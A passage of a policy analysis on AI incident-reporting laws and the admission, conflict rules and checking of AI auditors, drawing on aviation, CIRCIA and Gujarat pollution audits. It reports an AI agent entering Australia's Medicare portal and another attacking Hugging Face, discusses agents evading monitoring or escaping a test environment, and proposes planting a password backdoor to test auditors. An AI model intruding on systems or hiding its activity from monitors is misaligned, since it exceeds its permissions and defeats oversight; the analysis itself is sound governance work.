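
Signatories also promise an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The American laws allow later reports but do not require them, so an American authority might receive only a three-sentence initial report.

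Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control parts of a power grid. It has little practical effect until the act's high-risk rules begin to apply, and the EU has postponed them. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 protect the reports from outsiders, but neither reporting article stops a regulator from fining a provider based on what it reported.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

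On 18 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. Whether the laws above would have required OpenAI to report it sooner depends mainly on how each defines an incident.

SB 53 was already in force, and its definition does not depend on where an incident happens, but this event probably does not meet it. Entering a portal is not theft of model weights. The event may well have been a loss of control, but that counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An unsupervised cyberattack counts only if it does catastrophic harm. Under the remaining category, deception, OpenAI would probably have had to report if the agent had disguised its activity to get past the company's own monitoring and this showed materially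 greater catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so the answer there would be the same.

The federal bill would probably have covered the incident, because its definition includes "loss of control" of a model without requiring any injury. The bill does not define that phrase, and OpenAI could have argued that an agent that strays into one website is still under control because the company can switch it off. That argument seems weak if nobody at the company knew where the agent was.

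In Europe the answer is less certain. The AI Act's definition requires something like serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law, and unlawful access to patients' data might count as such a breach. The Code of Practice's category for cyberattacks fits the event more easily. Article 73 would probably not apply, because a general-purpose agent is not normally a high-risk system.

If the event had qualified everywhere, the clocks would have run as follows.

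| Rule | Clock starts | Latest possible deadline | Was 10 September in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Discovery in August | 15 September | Only if OpenAI discovered it on or after 26 August |
| RAISE Act, SB 315 and FRONTIER Act | Reasonable belief in August | 3 September | No |
| Code of Practice | Learning of the model's involvement in August | 5 September | No |

The deadlines in the table assume that OpenAI learned of the event on the last day of August. If it learned earlier, the delay was longer. Under the federal bill, the maximum fine on 10 September would have been between about $7 million and $37 million, depending on which day in August OpenAI learned of the event. Telling Australia would not have stopped the fine from growing, because the bill requires a report to the US Commerce Department. None of these laws requires a developer to tell a foreign government that its agent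 has entered that government's system, except perhaps through the 24-hour duty to warn an appropriate authority about imminent danger.

The table also shows that no reporting deadline would have been running between 18 June and August, a gap of at least six weeks. A duty to report that begins only when a company discovers an incident gives it no reason to look for one, and allows more time to companies that monitor their agents badly. The July attack on Hugging Face raised the same concern. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI did not notice its agent's activity until well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

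A drafter could have the reporting deadline run from when the developer knew or *should have known* of the incident. Regulators would then have to decide what monitoring a competent developer would have had, which is open to dispute, but developers could no longer gain extra time to report by being careless.

### What pilots get for confessing

The Medicare event was close to what aviation calls a near miss, in which something goes wrong that could have been much worse. The evidence for protecting reporters is strongest for near misses.

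On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly cleared the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting reports.

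The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove the identifying details and send back a dated receipt, keeping no record of who wrote the report. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still investigate and record a finding, but the pilot can produce the receipt, and the FAA will then impose no fine or suspension provided that:

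- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The pilot therefore gets two protections. The use limit stops the FAA from using the pilot's report as evidence, and the waiver removes the punishment even when the FAA has proved its case without the report. Those drafting AI reporting rules should expect fewer reports if they adopt only the use limit, because developers will worry that investigators can learn from a report where to look, even if they cannot quote it.

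NASA's aviation reporting system does not protect people who report crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to investigators, with the names still attached. This exclusion makes the system hard to copy into current AI laws. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm, so they resemble accidents, which get no immunity in aviation. The near misses that do get immunity there mostly fall outside SB 53, and nobody has to report them. SB 53 encourages voluntary reports only about less powerful models, and only of the same four kinds of incident.

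NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It received about 400 reports a month in the early years and roughly 100,000 a year by the end of the 2010s, and the total has passed two million. Some of the growth comes from heavier air traffic, online forms and airlines' own reporting programmes, which forward many of their reports to NASA. Some pilots also file after any small slip because the receipt may protect them from a penalty. These reports inflate the count, though a report filed out of self-interest can still describe a real hazard.

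### Denmark changes three rules at once

Denmark's aviation reporting system is closer to the AI laws because reporting there is compulsory. Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes could be prosecuted, and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom-of-information law. Controllers filed about 15 reports a year. After the head of their union explained the problem on national television, parliament changed the law.

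The new law required controllers to report and made failure to do so punishable. A controller who reported within 72 hours could not be prosecuted, or disciplined by their employer, unless there had been an accident, sabotage, or negligence caused by drink or drugs. The law also kept the reports confidential and made it an offence for the officials handling them to breach that confidentiality. The American AI laws have no such penalty. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic service Naviair, wrote in a 2003 paper that 20 reports arrived in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year.

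The rise from 15 to 980 reports is too large to be chance. Controllers had plainly been leaving many incidents unreported, and something in the reform changed that. The counts do not show which part was responsible, because Parliament introduced the duty, the immunity and the penalty for leaks together, after a public debate that would have made controllers more aware of reporting anyway. A country that copied only the duty might see a similar rise or almost none.

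The rise in reports after the law also does not show that flying became safer, because controllers may have been hiding less, reporting more trivial events, or making more mistakes. A better test would compare the reports with a record that does not depend on anyone's honesty, such as radar data showing when two aircraft came too close. If controllers reported a third of those events before the law and nearly all of them afterwards, candour would have improved regardless of the total number of reports. Similarly, an AI authority could check how many of the incidents discovered independently by customers, victims or security firms the developer had already reported.

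A few AI developers are also in a very different position from a few hundred Danish air traffic controllers. A controller decides alone whether to report, remembers the event and fears losing their job. At a developer, an engineer may see the problem, a manager may describe it, and a lawyer may decide what to send. The Danish law removed the controllers' main fear, but a developer may fear its investors' reaction more than the regulator's.

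### CIRCIA's bargain

The closest American model for protecting companies that report is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA. It will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report major cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them.

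Federal, state and local governments generally may not use information obtained solely from a CIRCIA report to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it, unless the regulator accepts that report in place of its own. The report itself, and any document created only to prepare it, cannot be used as evidence in court or obtained by an opponent in a lawsuit. The company's ordinary records stay available, so a victim can still use the server logs to prove what happened.

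A company that stays silent loses this protection. If CISA suspects an unreported incident, it can ask the company for information, and if it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena. The Justice Department can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and a company that still refuses risks contempt. CISA may also pass what it obtains by subpoena to prosecutors and regulators, who may use it against the company. Companies therefore have a strong reason to report, even though CIRCIA does not fine them for silence.

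CIRCIA has little track record because companies have no duty to report until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 that it expected to cover about 316,000 organisations. It missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026. That date could slip again, so the rule's current status is worth checking before relying on it.

CIRCIA also protects companies that others have attacked. Protecting a hacked hospital is easy to defend, even if its passwords were weak. In the Medicare case, the developer owned the agent that intruded, and the Australian government was the victim. Lawmakers could still borrow CIRCIA's rules for AI, but they would have to justify protecting the party that may have caused the harm.

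The protections would also have to bind every recipient. California, New York and Illinois will each let a developer satisfy the state's reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, once the state has designated one. New York requires the developer to send the state a copy of the federal report at the same time. If a federal AI law protected only information obtained "solely" through the federal report, as CIRCIA does, New York's copy could fall outside the protection, and the state's attorney general could use it.

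### Protecting the company or its staff

Employees are usually the first to notice an incident, and some of them will have helped to cause it. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect staff who manage the risk of critical incidents. A covered employee who sues has to show only that their report contributed to how the company treated them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut has enacted comparable protections, with the ban on retaliation in effect from October 2026.

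These rules protect someone who reports another person's failing much better than someone who reports their own. Suppose an engineer leaves a test environment connected to the internet, an AI agent escapes, and the engineer tells the safety team. If the law covers the disclosure, the company cannot legally punish the engineer for it, but it can dismiss them for the mistake if it proves it would have done so without the disclosure. The engineer also may not be among the people the law protects. Denmark's law would have protected an air traffic controller in the same position, because it barred the employer from disciplining anyone who reported an honest error in time.

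Immunity is easier to defend for individual staff than for companies. The public gives up little by granting it, since the American AI laws fine companies rather than engineers, and it makes it harder for a company to keep an incident secret. It would need to exclude deliberate wrongdoing and crime, as aviation's rules do. Protecting staff is not enough to ensure reporting, however, because the company has the duty to report, holds the logs and decides what to send.

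Immunity for the company has a worse history. Under a separate FAA programme, airlines that disclose their own violations avoid a fine if they stop the violation at once and fix its cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used it to disclose that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. Southwest told the FAA that the violation had stopped, but it kept flying the aircraft for another eight days, and the FAA supervisor responsible for the airline let it. Inspectors later found cracks in several of the aircraft. The matter became public only because two FAA inspectors took it to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

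Critics of immunity fear that a large company will have its compliance department disclose every violation and act as if that settled the matter, while a small company may not even know the programme exists. They also fear that the regulator, pleased by the flow of information, may come to see the large company as a partner and stop checking what it reports.

But Southwest did not meet the programme's conditions, and the immunity failed because nobody enforced them. A drafter can make such conditions harder to ignore. Protection could begin only after someone outside the company has confirmed the repair, and it could lapse if the same fault returns, much as a pilot loses the waiver for five years after a finding of violation. It should never cover a false report, and it need not affect victims' claims for compensation.

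For AI, it makes sense to start by protecting reports of the near misses that the state laws leave out. A developer that promptly reported an event like the Medicare intrusion would not be fined on the basis of its report if nobody was hurt and the company fixed the cause. The reporting duty and the fine would stay the same for deaths, serious injuries and stolen weights. The state would give up very little, since under present law it would probably never have received the report.

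## Admitting auditors and setting their integrity rules

Even a candid incident report is the developer's own account of what went wrong. Auditors check such accounts, so a law that relies on auditors has to keep out people who are unfit for the work and punish those who do it dishonestly.

A state can cancel only a status that it has granted, so punishment depends on requiring auditors to apply before they start work. The application also creates evidence. If an auditor hides a conflict of interest on the form, an investigator can compare the form with the facts. Without a form, the auditor would only have failed to mention the conflict.

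Punishment also depends on a written rule that existed before the breach. An auditor accused of lacking "independence" can argue for months about what the word means, but a rule against using anyone who worked for the client in the past year leaves much less to dispute, because payroll records will show whether it was broken. Precise rules miss conflicts that the drafter did not foresee, such as a lead auditor whose husband runs the developer's safety team, so a good code also needs a general clause to cover them.

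### Who has to apply, and what they must show

California's AB 1405 makes registration compulsory for AI auditors from 1 January 2029, even for audits that clients request voluntarily, but the requirements are easy to meet. Under the text on CalMatters, an applicant must describe its services, list the California laws under which it audits and file a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards that the auditor applies and give the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. The Government Operations Agency publishes this information but has no duty to check whether the methods work.

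AB 1405 lets the state remove a registered auditor that breaks the rules, but it sets no penalty for a firm that violates the ban on unregistered auditing. The Attorney General could probably sue such a firm under California's unfair competition law and ask a court to stop it, but the usual maximum fine under that law is $2,500 per violation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates very loosely that even a light audit of a frontier developer could cost $300,000 to $600,000. A drafter who copies AB 1405 should add a penalty in proportion to fees like these.

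SB 813 creates a voluntary designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must write the criteria by 1 January 2028, but the law sets no date for designating the first IVO. According to the text on GovBuddy, an applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and documents that let the agency verify its claims. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess risk, employs people with enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers' staff will help set the criteria for their own auditors. This is hard to avoid because few other people know the systems.

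The enacted law gives a developer less reason to hire an IVO than the bill's first version would have. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes that version as offering a certified developer a rebuttable presumption against liability, which an injured person would have had to overcome. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows an identified standard counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

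Illinois does not approve auditors before they start work. SB 315 requires the auditor to be competent and to have no financial interest in the developer, but the developer chooses the auditor and so is the first to judge whether it meets these requirements. According to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Illinois audit report must list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest they have, and describe how the auditor manages conflicts. The lead auditor must sign the report. A reader could therefore discover that the developer chose an unsuitable auditor, but only after the audit was over.

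#### The federal licence

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of auditor. A "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would hire a compliance auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The compliance auditor would not need a licence but would have to show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other.

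The very largest developers would also need a licensed IVO, which would judge whether the safety framework was good enough. The bill from the U.S. House of Representatives would make each applicant for a licence submit a plan covering:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use to judge a developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards;
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had carried it out;
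- how it would keep its methods up to date as models and companies changed;
- any subcontractors it would use;
- the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could grant the licence only after finding, among other things, that the applicant has demonstrated its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry". The Under Secretary would also have to find that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

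An IVO that seriously departed from its plan could lose its licence, so the plan would serve as a written rule. This approach suits a field whose methods change every few months, because Congress would not have to write the methods into law. Applicants would have a reason to promise as little as possible, but the Under Secretary could reject a plan that was too weak.

The required finding on adequacy is too demanding, however. An auditor can discover that a model is unsafe and recommend a repair, but only the developer can carry it out. Read literally, the test might exclude every honest applicant. The largest developers would then never have to hire an IVO, because that duty begins only a year after the government licenses the first one with capacity to take a client. A better test would be whether the plan is adequate to *detect* unacceptable risk.

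#### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU's admission rules for auditors are the most demanding already in law. Under Article 31 of the AI Act, a notified body must have enough competent staff, suitable cybersecurity and, in most cases, liability insurance. It must be independent of the company whose system it assesses and of that company's competitors. Neither the body nor its staff may take part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, and it may not do consultancy work that would compromise its independence. A national authority checks all this before the body can start, and the European Commission and other member states can object. But few AI systems need a notified body, because the act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. Frontier models as such are not subject to this process.

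### What the integrity rules forbid

AB 1405 has the most detailed conflict rules of the American laws. A registered auditor:

- may not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
- may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed or operated for the client;
- may not assign a person who, within the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for, or participation in, what the audit covers.

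Individuals may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the client while working on its audit. The auditor must also assemble a team with enough combined expertise for the work. The law's ten-year record-keeping rule makes the other rules easier to enforce, because an investigator can find out who worked on an audit long after they have left.

The enacted job-seeking rule is weaker than the 2025 version of the bill, which barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. An auditor can now sign a favourable report on a developer and apply for a job there days later. A plausible reason for the change is that researchers may refuse to work as auditors if doing so bars them from the best-paid jobs in the field for a year. But companies commonly win auditors' goodwill through the prospect of a job, even when nobody mentions it during the audit. Brundage and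 colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers.

The 2025 version also barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The enacted law has no such clause. It does require auditors to exercise "independent, objective, and impartial professional judgment" in reporting their findings. A deliberate lie surely breaks that rule, but the old wording would have been easier to apply.

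As with confidentiality, licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following those of their own profession. Accountants already have detailed independence rules and decades of cases interpreting them, so the exemption spares firms from following two codes. But two auditors of the same developer may then be held to different standards. The accountants' rules cover independence and general competence, and were not written for judging whether a model could break out of its test environment.

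SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's rule for compliance auditors also ban payment that depends on the result. Under SB 813, an IVO may accept reasonable market rates, but neither payment nor its amount may depend on what the IVO finds. The IVO must also be operationally and managerially independent of the company it assesses.

### Shares, dominant clients and payment

These rules are hard to apply because many of the people best qualified to audit a frontier developer used to work for one, and some still own part of it. Brundage and colleagues discuss this problem at length. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in how much auditing the law requires. But their proposals on independence would mostly restrict their own organisations, so self-interest is less of a worry here.

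Under one proposal, a lead auditor should own no direct stake in the developer and should disclose any indirect one. Other members of the team could keep their shares if they disclosed them. Banning the whole team from owning shares might leave too few auditors, and former employees of a private company often cannot sell their shares quickly. Indirect stakes are harder to define, because anyone with a pension in an index fund may own a small stake in several AI developers.

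The proposal concerns shares in the company under audit, but shares in a rival can also bias an auditor, because the auditor would profit from a damning report. The EU's rule covers this by requiring independence from competitors, and the FRONTIER Act's finding on the whole industry would cover it too. The rule for the bill's compliance auditors would not, because it mentions only financial interests between the auditor and the client. It is also unclear whether that rule would apply to shares owned by an auditor's employee rather than by the firm.

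Brundage and colleagues note that other professions usually treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An auditor whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least ten clients to stay within 10%, or seven to stay within 15%. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a specialist auditor would have to audit nearly all of them, and its mistakes would then affect the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, but they do not propose a figure. An auditor could also reduce its dependence on each client by taking on other work, which favours large accounting firms over small groups of specialists.

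Payment by the audited company is the hardest of these problems to solve. A ban on conditional fees stops a developer from paying $1 million for a pass and nothing for a fail, but the developer can still pay $1 million either way and hire a different auditor next year. Brundage and colleagues make the same point and want research into other ways of paying, with progress by the end of 2026. They would require payment from a source other than the developer for the two most demanding of their four audit levels, which they consider out of reach for now. The AI developer Anthropic has suggested government money or a pooled fund, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. None of the American laws has adopted either idea, and all of them let the developer choose its auditor.

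Until that changes, a law could at least make it harder to drop an auditor quietly. When a company listed on a US stock exchange replaces its financial auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements, and the old auditor must say whether it agrees with that description. The two California laws and the FRONTIER Act's audit provisions have no equivalent, though one would be easy to add.

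Some evaluators have begun to set their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, recommends its voluntary standard, AEF-1, as a baseline for contracts with developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 prohibits payment that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client, and protects their freedom to choose their own methods. An evaluator that signs up to AEF-1 and then ignores it loses no legal status, but a regulator could make the standard binding by including it in the conditions of registration.

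### An evaluator with one big client

Suppose an evaluator earns 40% of its income from one developer, which now wants to hire it for an audit. One member of the proposed team left the developer nine months ago, and nobody involved owns shares in the developer. The table applies each rule as if it were in force and covered this audit.

| Rule | 40% of income from the developer | Team member who left nine months ago |
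|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Probably allowed if the money is reasonable pay for covered audits; doubtful if much of it is for other work | Barred for three more months if the old job materially involved what the audit covers |
| SB 813 | For the agency to judge; market-rate fees are acceptable in themselves | No fixed waiting period; the agency could set one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably allowed, since an audit fee is not normally a "financial interest" | Allowed; the report must name the person and disclose any conflict |
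| FRONTIER Act, compliance auditor | Probably allowed, if no payment depends on the result | Allowed, with the same disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVO | Might prevent the evaluator from getting a licence | No fixed waiting period; regulations would cover conflicts |
| EU AI Act, notified body | Assessment fees allowed; consultancy probably not | No fixed waiting period; the person must be impartial and no longer involved in development |

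None of these rules sets a maximum share of income. AB 1405 comes closest to dealing with the issue, but it provides that reasonable compensation for a covered audit is not "by itself" a prohibited interest, and the evaluator would rely on that exception. The words "by itself" leave room for a regulator to reply that it objects to the dependence rather than the fee. If part of the 40% came from helping to build the developer's safety controls, the evaluator could not audit those controls.

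By the benchmarks of other professions, 40% of income from one developer is far too high. An evaluator that earns this share from a $1 million contract has a total income of $2.5 million, and would need $10 million to bring the share down to 10%. Few evaluators could grow that much quickly, so a strict cap would probably exclude most small ones. A drafter might instead require disclosure at 15% and a second auditor's review above 30%, and lower both thresholds as the market grows.

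Under AB 1405, whether the former employee can join the audit depends on the job they did. Someone who ran the developer's safety tests must stay off an audit of those tests for another three months, but someone who handled its payroll need not. The rule bars only the person, so the evaluator can go ahead with the rest of the team if it still has the necessary expertise. If the evaluator were a licensed accounting firm, its profession's rules would apply instead. Those rules broadly bar people from an engagement that covers any period when they worked for the client, so the former employee would also have to stay off an audit of the past year.

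Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts. AB 1405 would probably not allow this during its 12-month cooling-off period, because it makes no exception for small roles. The FRONTIER Act has no fixed cooling-off period and would allow it more easily, though an IVO's subcontractors would have to follow the same conflict rules as the IVO. However, a subcontractor could do most of the work while a nominal lead auditor signs the report. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that requiring the lead auditor's signature may reduce it.

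### Registering auditors before there are standards

Business groups opposed AB 1405 mainly because they thought it came too early. In *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a letter to the state Senate, the Business Software Alliance called AI auditing "immature" and argued that the field lacked comprehensive auditing standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct, and enough resources to do the work. The group's members include OpenAI, which would be audited, and the accounting firm EY, which might do the auditing. The group wanted international bodies to set the standards and preferred that companies assess the impact of their own systems.

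At a Senate hearing in July 2025, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce said that a registry without clear standards would promote "inconsistent or questionable audit quality" and breed distrust, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the hearing. The fear is that customers will take registration as a certificate of quality, so registering will make a poor auditor look better.

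The sponsor replied that the bill did not require anyone to have an audit and only made auditors accountable. TechEquity Action, a supporter, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a new field needs structure and standards to grow. On this view, the state should set up a register before standards mature, because auditors develop standards by doing audits, and the state can remove bad auditors in the meantime only if it has a register.

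The supporters are right that a register helps even without settled technical standards. Rules against an auditor negotiating for a job with its client, or certifying a control that it built, don't depend on those standards. The opponents' own demands also support a register. A letter from the Chamber and three technology groups, quoted by the Assembly committee, asked for auditors who face legal consequences for misconduct, and the state would struggle to impose those consequences without knowing who the auditors are.

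The objection still applies to the quality of the audits. Legislators moved mandatory registration from 2027 to 2029 and added the rule on expertise, but AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a seven-member commission to write standards. The Chamber opposed that too, arguing that seven people could not know enough about every use of AI, and the enacted law has no commission. The agency will identify existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs, but neither law requires anyone to write the missing ones.

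The law also makes the misplaced trust that the Chamber fears more likely. An auditor must display its registration number on all advertising for covered audits, but the law requires the notice that registration is not a state endorsement only on the agency's website, where many customers will never see it. The agency could use its rulemaking power to require the notice in advertisements too.

It could also require registered auditors to follow the operating procedure they file. AB 1405 makes them submit one but does not expressly require them to follow it. Under such a requirement, the agency could act against an auditor that skipped its own tests, even before the profession had agreed on which tests all auditors should run.

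## Finding out when an auditor has broken the rules

An agency can punish an auditor for not running its own tests only if it finds out. The Indian state of Gujarat had severe penalties for dishonest auditors but almost no way to catch them. In 1996 its High Court ordered heavily polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. The pollution regulator certified the auditors, recertified them every two years and could decertify any that filed inaccurate reports. But by 2009 the regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200, less than it cost to take the measurements.

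Bad audits are easy to hide because outsiders see the auditor's conclusions but not the work behind them. If a model is safe, a careless audit produces the same clean report as a careful one, so the carelessness may never be discovered. To catch such auditors, an authority can repeat their tests, read their files or inspect their offices without warning. It can also wait for a complaint, or for an incident that contradicts the report.

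### An experiment on 473 factories

The best evidence is for repeating the tests. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with Gujarat's regulator. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private auditor, and chose about half of them at random for a new system. The rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

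- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, which was enough to do the work properly. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when or where they would happen.
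- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings at these plants as within the legal limit. The results were worse for particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Honest errors would have fallen on both sides of the limit, so the auditors were almost certainly inventing many of these readings.

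Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants with back-checks. This suggests that the improvement came from the new incentives rather than from better firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

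The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was small. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report, and better detection changes a firm's behavior only if the firm expects a penalty.

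Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. The parts also support each other, so a drafter who copies only one should not expect an 80% improvement. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, and auditors would still win business by being lenient if they were not randomly assigned.

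Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they call these numbers "far from definitive". They also warn that the effect might weaken if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. According to J-PAL, Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state in 2015, using software to assign auditors so that neither auditors nor officials could choose the assignments.

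### Repeating an AI auditor's tests

AI auditors have the same incentive to please their clients as Gujarat's auditors did, because the developer chooses and pays them. Their work is much harder to check. In Gujarat, a college could go to the same outlet ten days later, use the same equipment and compare one number with a legal limit.

A second auditor can check some AI audit work by repeating it. If a test is automated, with fixed questions and fixed scoring, the second auditor can reproduce the score using the same version of the model, the same settings and the first auditor's scripts. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the second auditor should decide in advance how large a difference between the two scores would be suspicious. Developers also replace models every few months, so the law would have to make them keep the audited version available.

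Two honest auditors can reach different judgements about catastrophic risk, because whether a model appears able to help build a weapon depends partly on how skilled the tester is at drawing out its abilities. No later measurement can settle which auditor was right, since a catastrophe that has not happened may still have been likely. A disagreement between auditors is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that either of them lied.

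With so few developers, it would also be better for back-checks to repeat 20% of the tests in every audit than to check 20% of the audits. If eight developers each had one audit a year, checking 20% of the audits would mean only one or two checks a year, and most dishonest auditors would escape detection. Suppose instead that a second auditor repeats 20 of an audit's 100 tests, chosen at random. If the first auditor invented 10 of the results, the second has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If the first auditor invented only one result, the chance falls to 20%, but one false result usually matters less.

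Every back-check gives more people access to the developer's secrets, so a government testing team with its own secrecy rules might be a better choice than a rival auditor. A rival could also gain business by discrediting the first auditor.

Random assignment would be harder too. More than 30 audit firms worked in the Gujarat experiment, but few organisations can test a frontier model, and conflicts of interest would rule some of them out. An auditor also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where starting with a new client is costly, as in financial auditing. An AI authority could pick an auditor at random from three or four qualified candidates and assign it for three years. Even with so few candidates, this would stop a developer from dismissing an auditor for finding problems.

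The authority could also test an auditor with a fault that the authority already knows about. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for the checks secretly changes the thing under inspection and sees whether the inspector reports the change. For AI, the authority could ask a developer to hide a specific fault in a copy of a model, such as a password that switches off its safeguards, and give that copy to the auditor. The authority would then know at least one thing the auditor should find, which it usually doesn't in audits of catastrophic risk. An auditor that missed the fault might be incompetent or might not have looked, and its files should help show which. The authority should plant the fault itself if it can, because a developer might prefer to help the auditor and reveal the secret.

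### Reading the auditor's files

When nobody can repeat a test, an inspector can at least check that the auditor did the work it claimed. The best-known system of this kind is for financial auditors in the United States. It is run by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The board inspects audit firms with 100 or more listed clients every year, and those with fewer at least once every three years. Its inspectors read the files of selected audits, most chosen because they look risky and a few chosen at random.

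The most serious inspection finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The client's accounts may still have been correct. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
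|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The first four firms in the table, the "Big Four", had a combined rate of 8% in 2025, down from 20% the year before. Other auditors did much worse. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026), inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025. Inspectors mostly choose risky audits, so these rates do not describe all audits, but they show that licensed professionals with detailed standards often sign opinions they cannot support.

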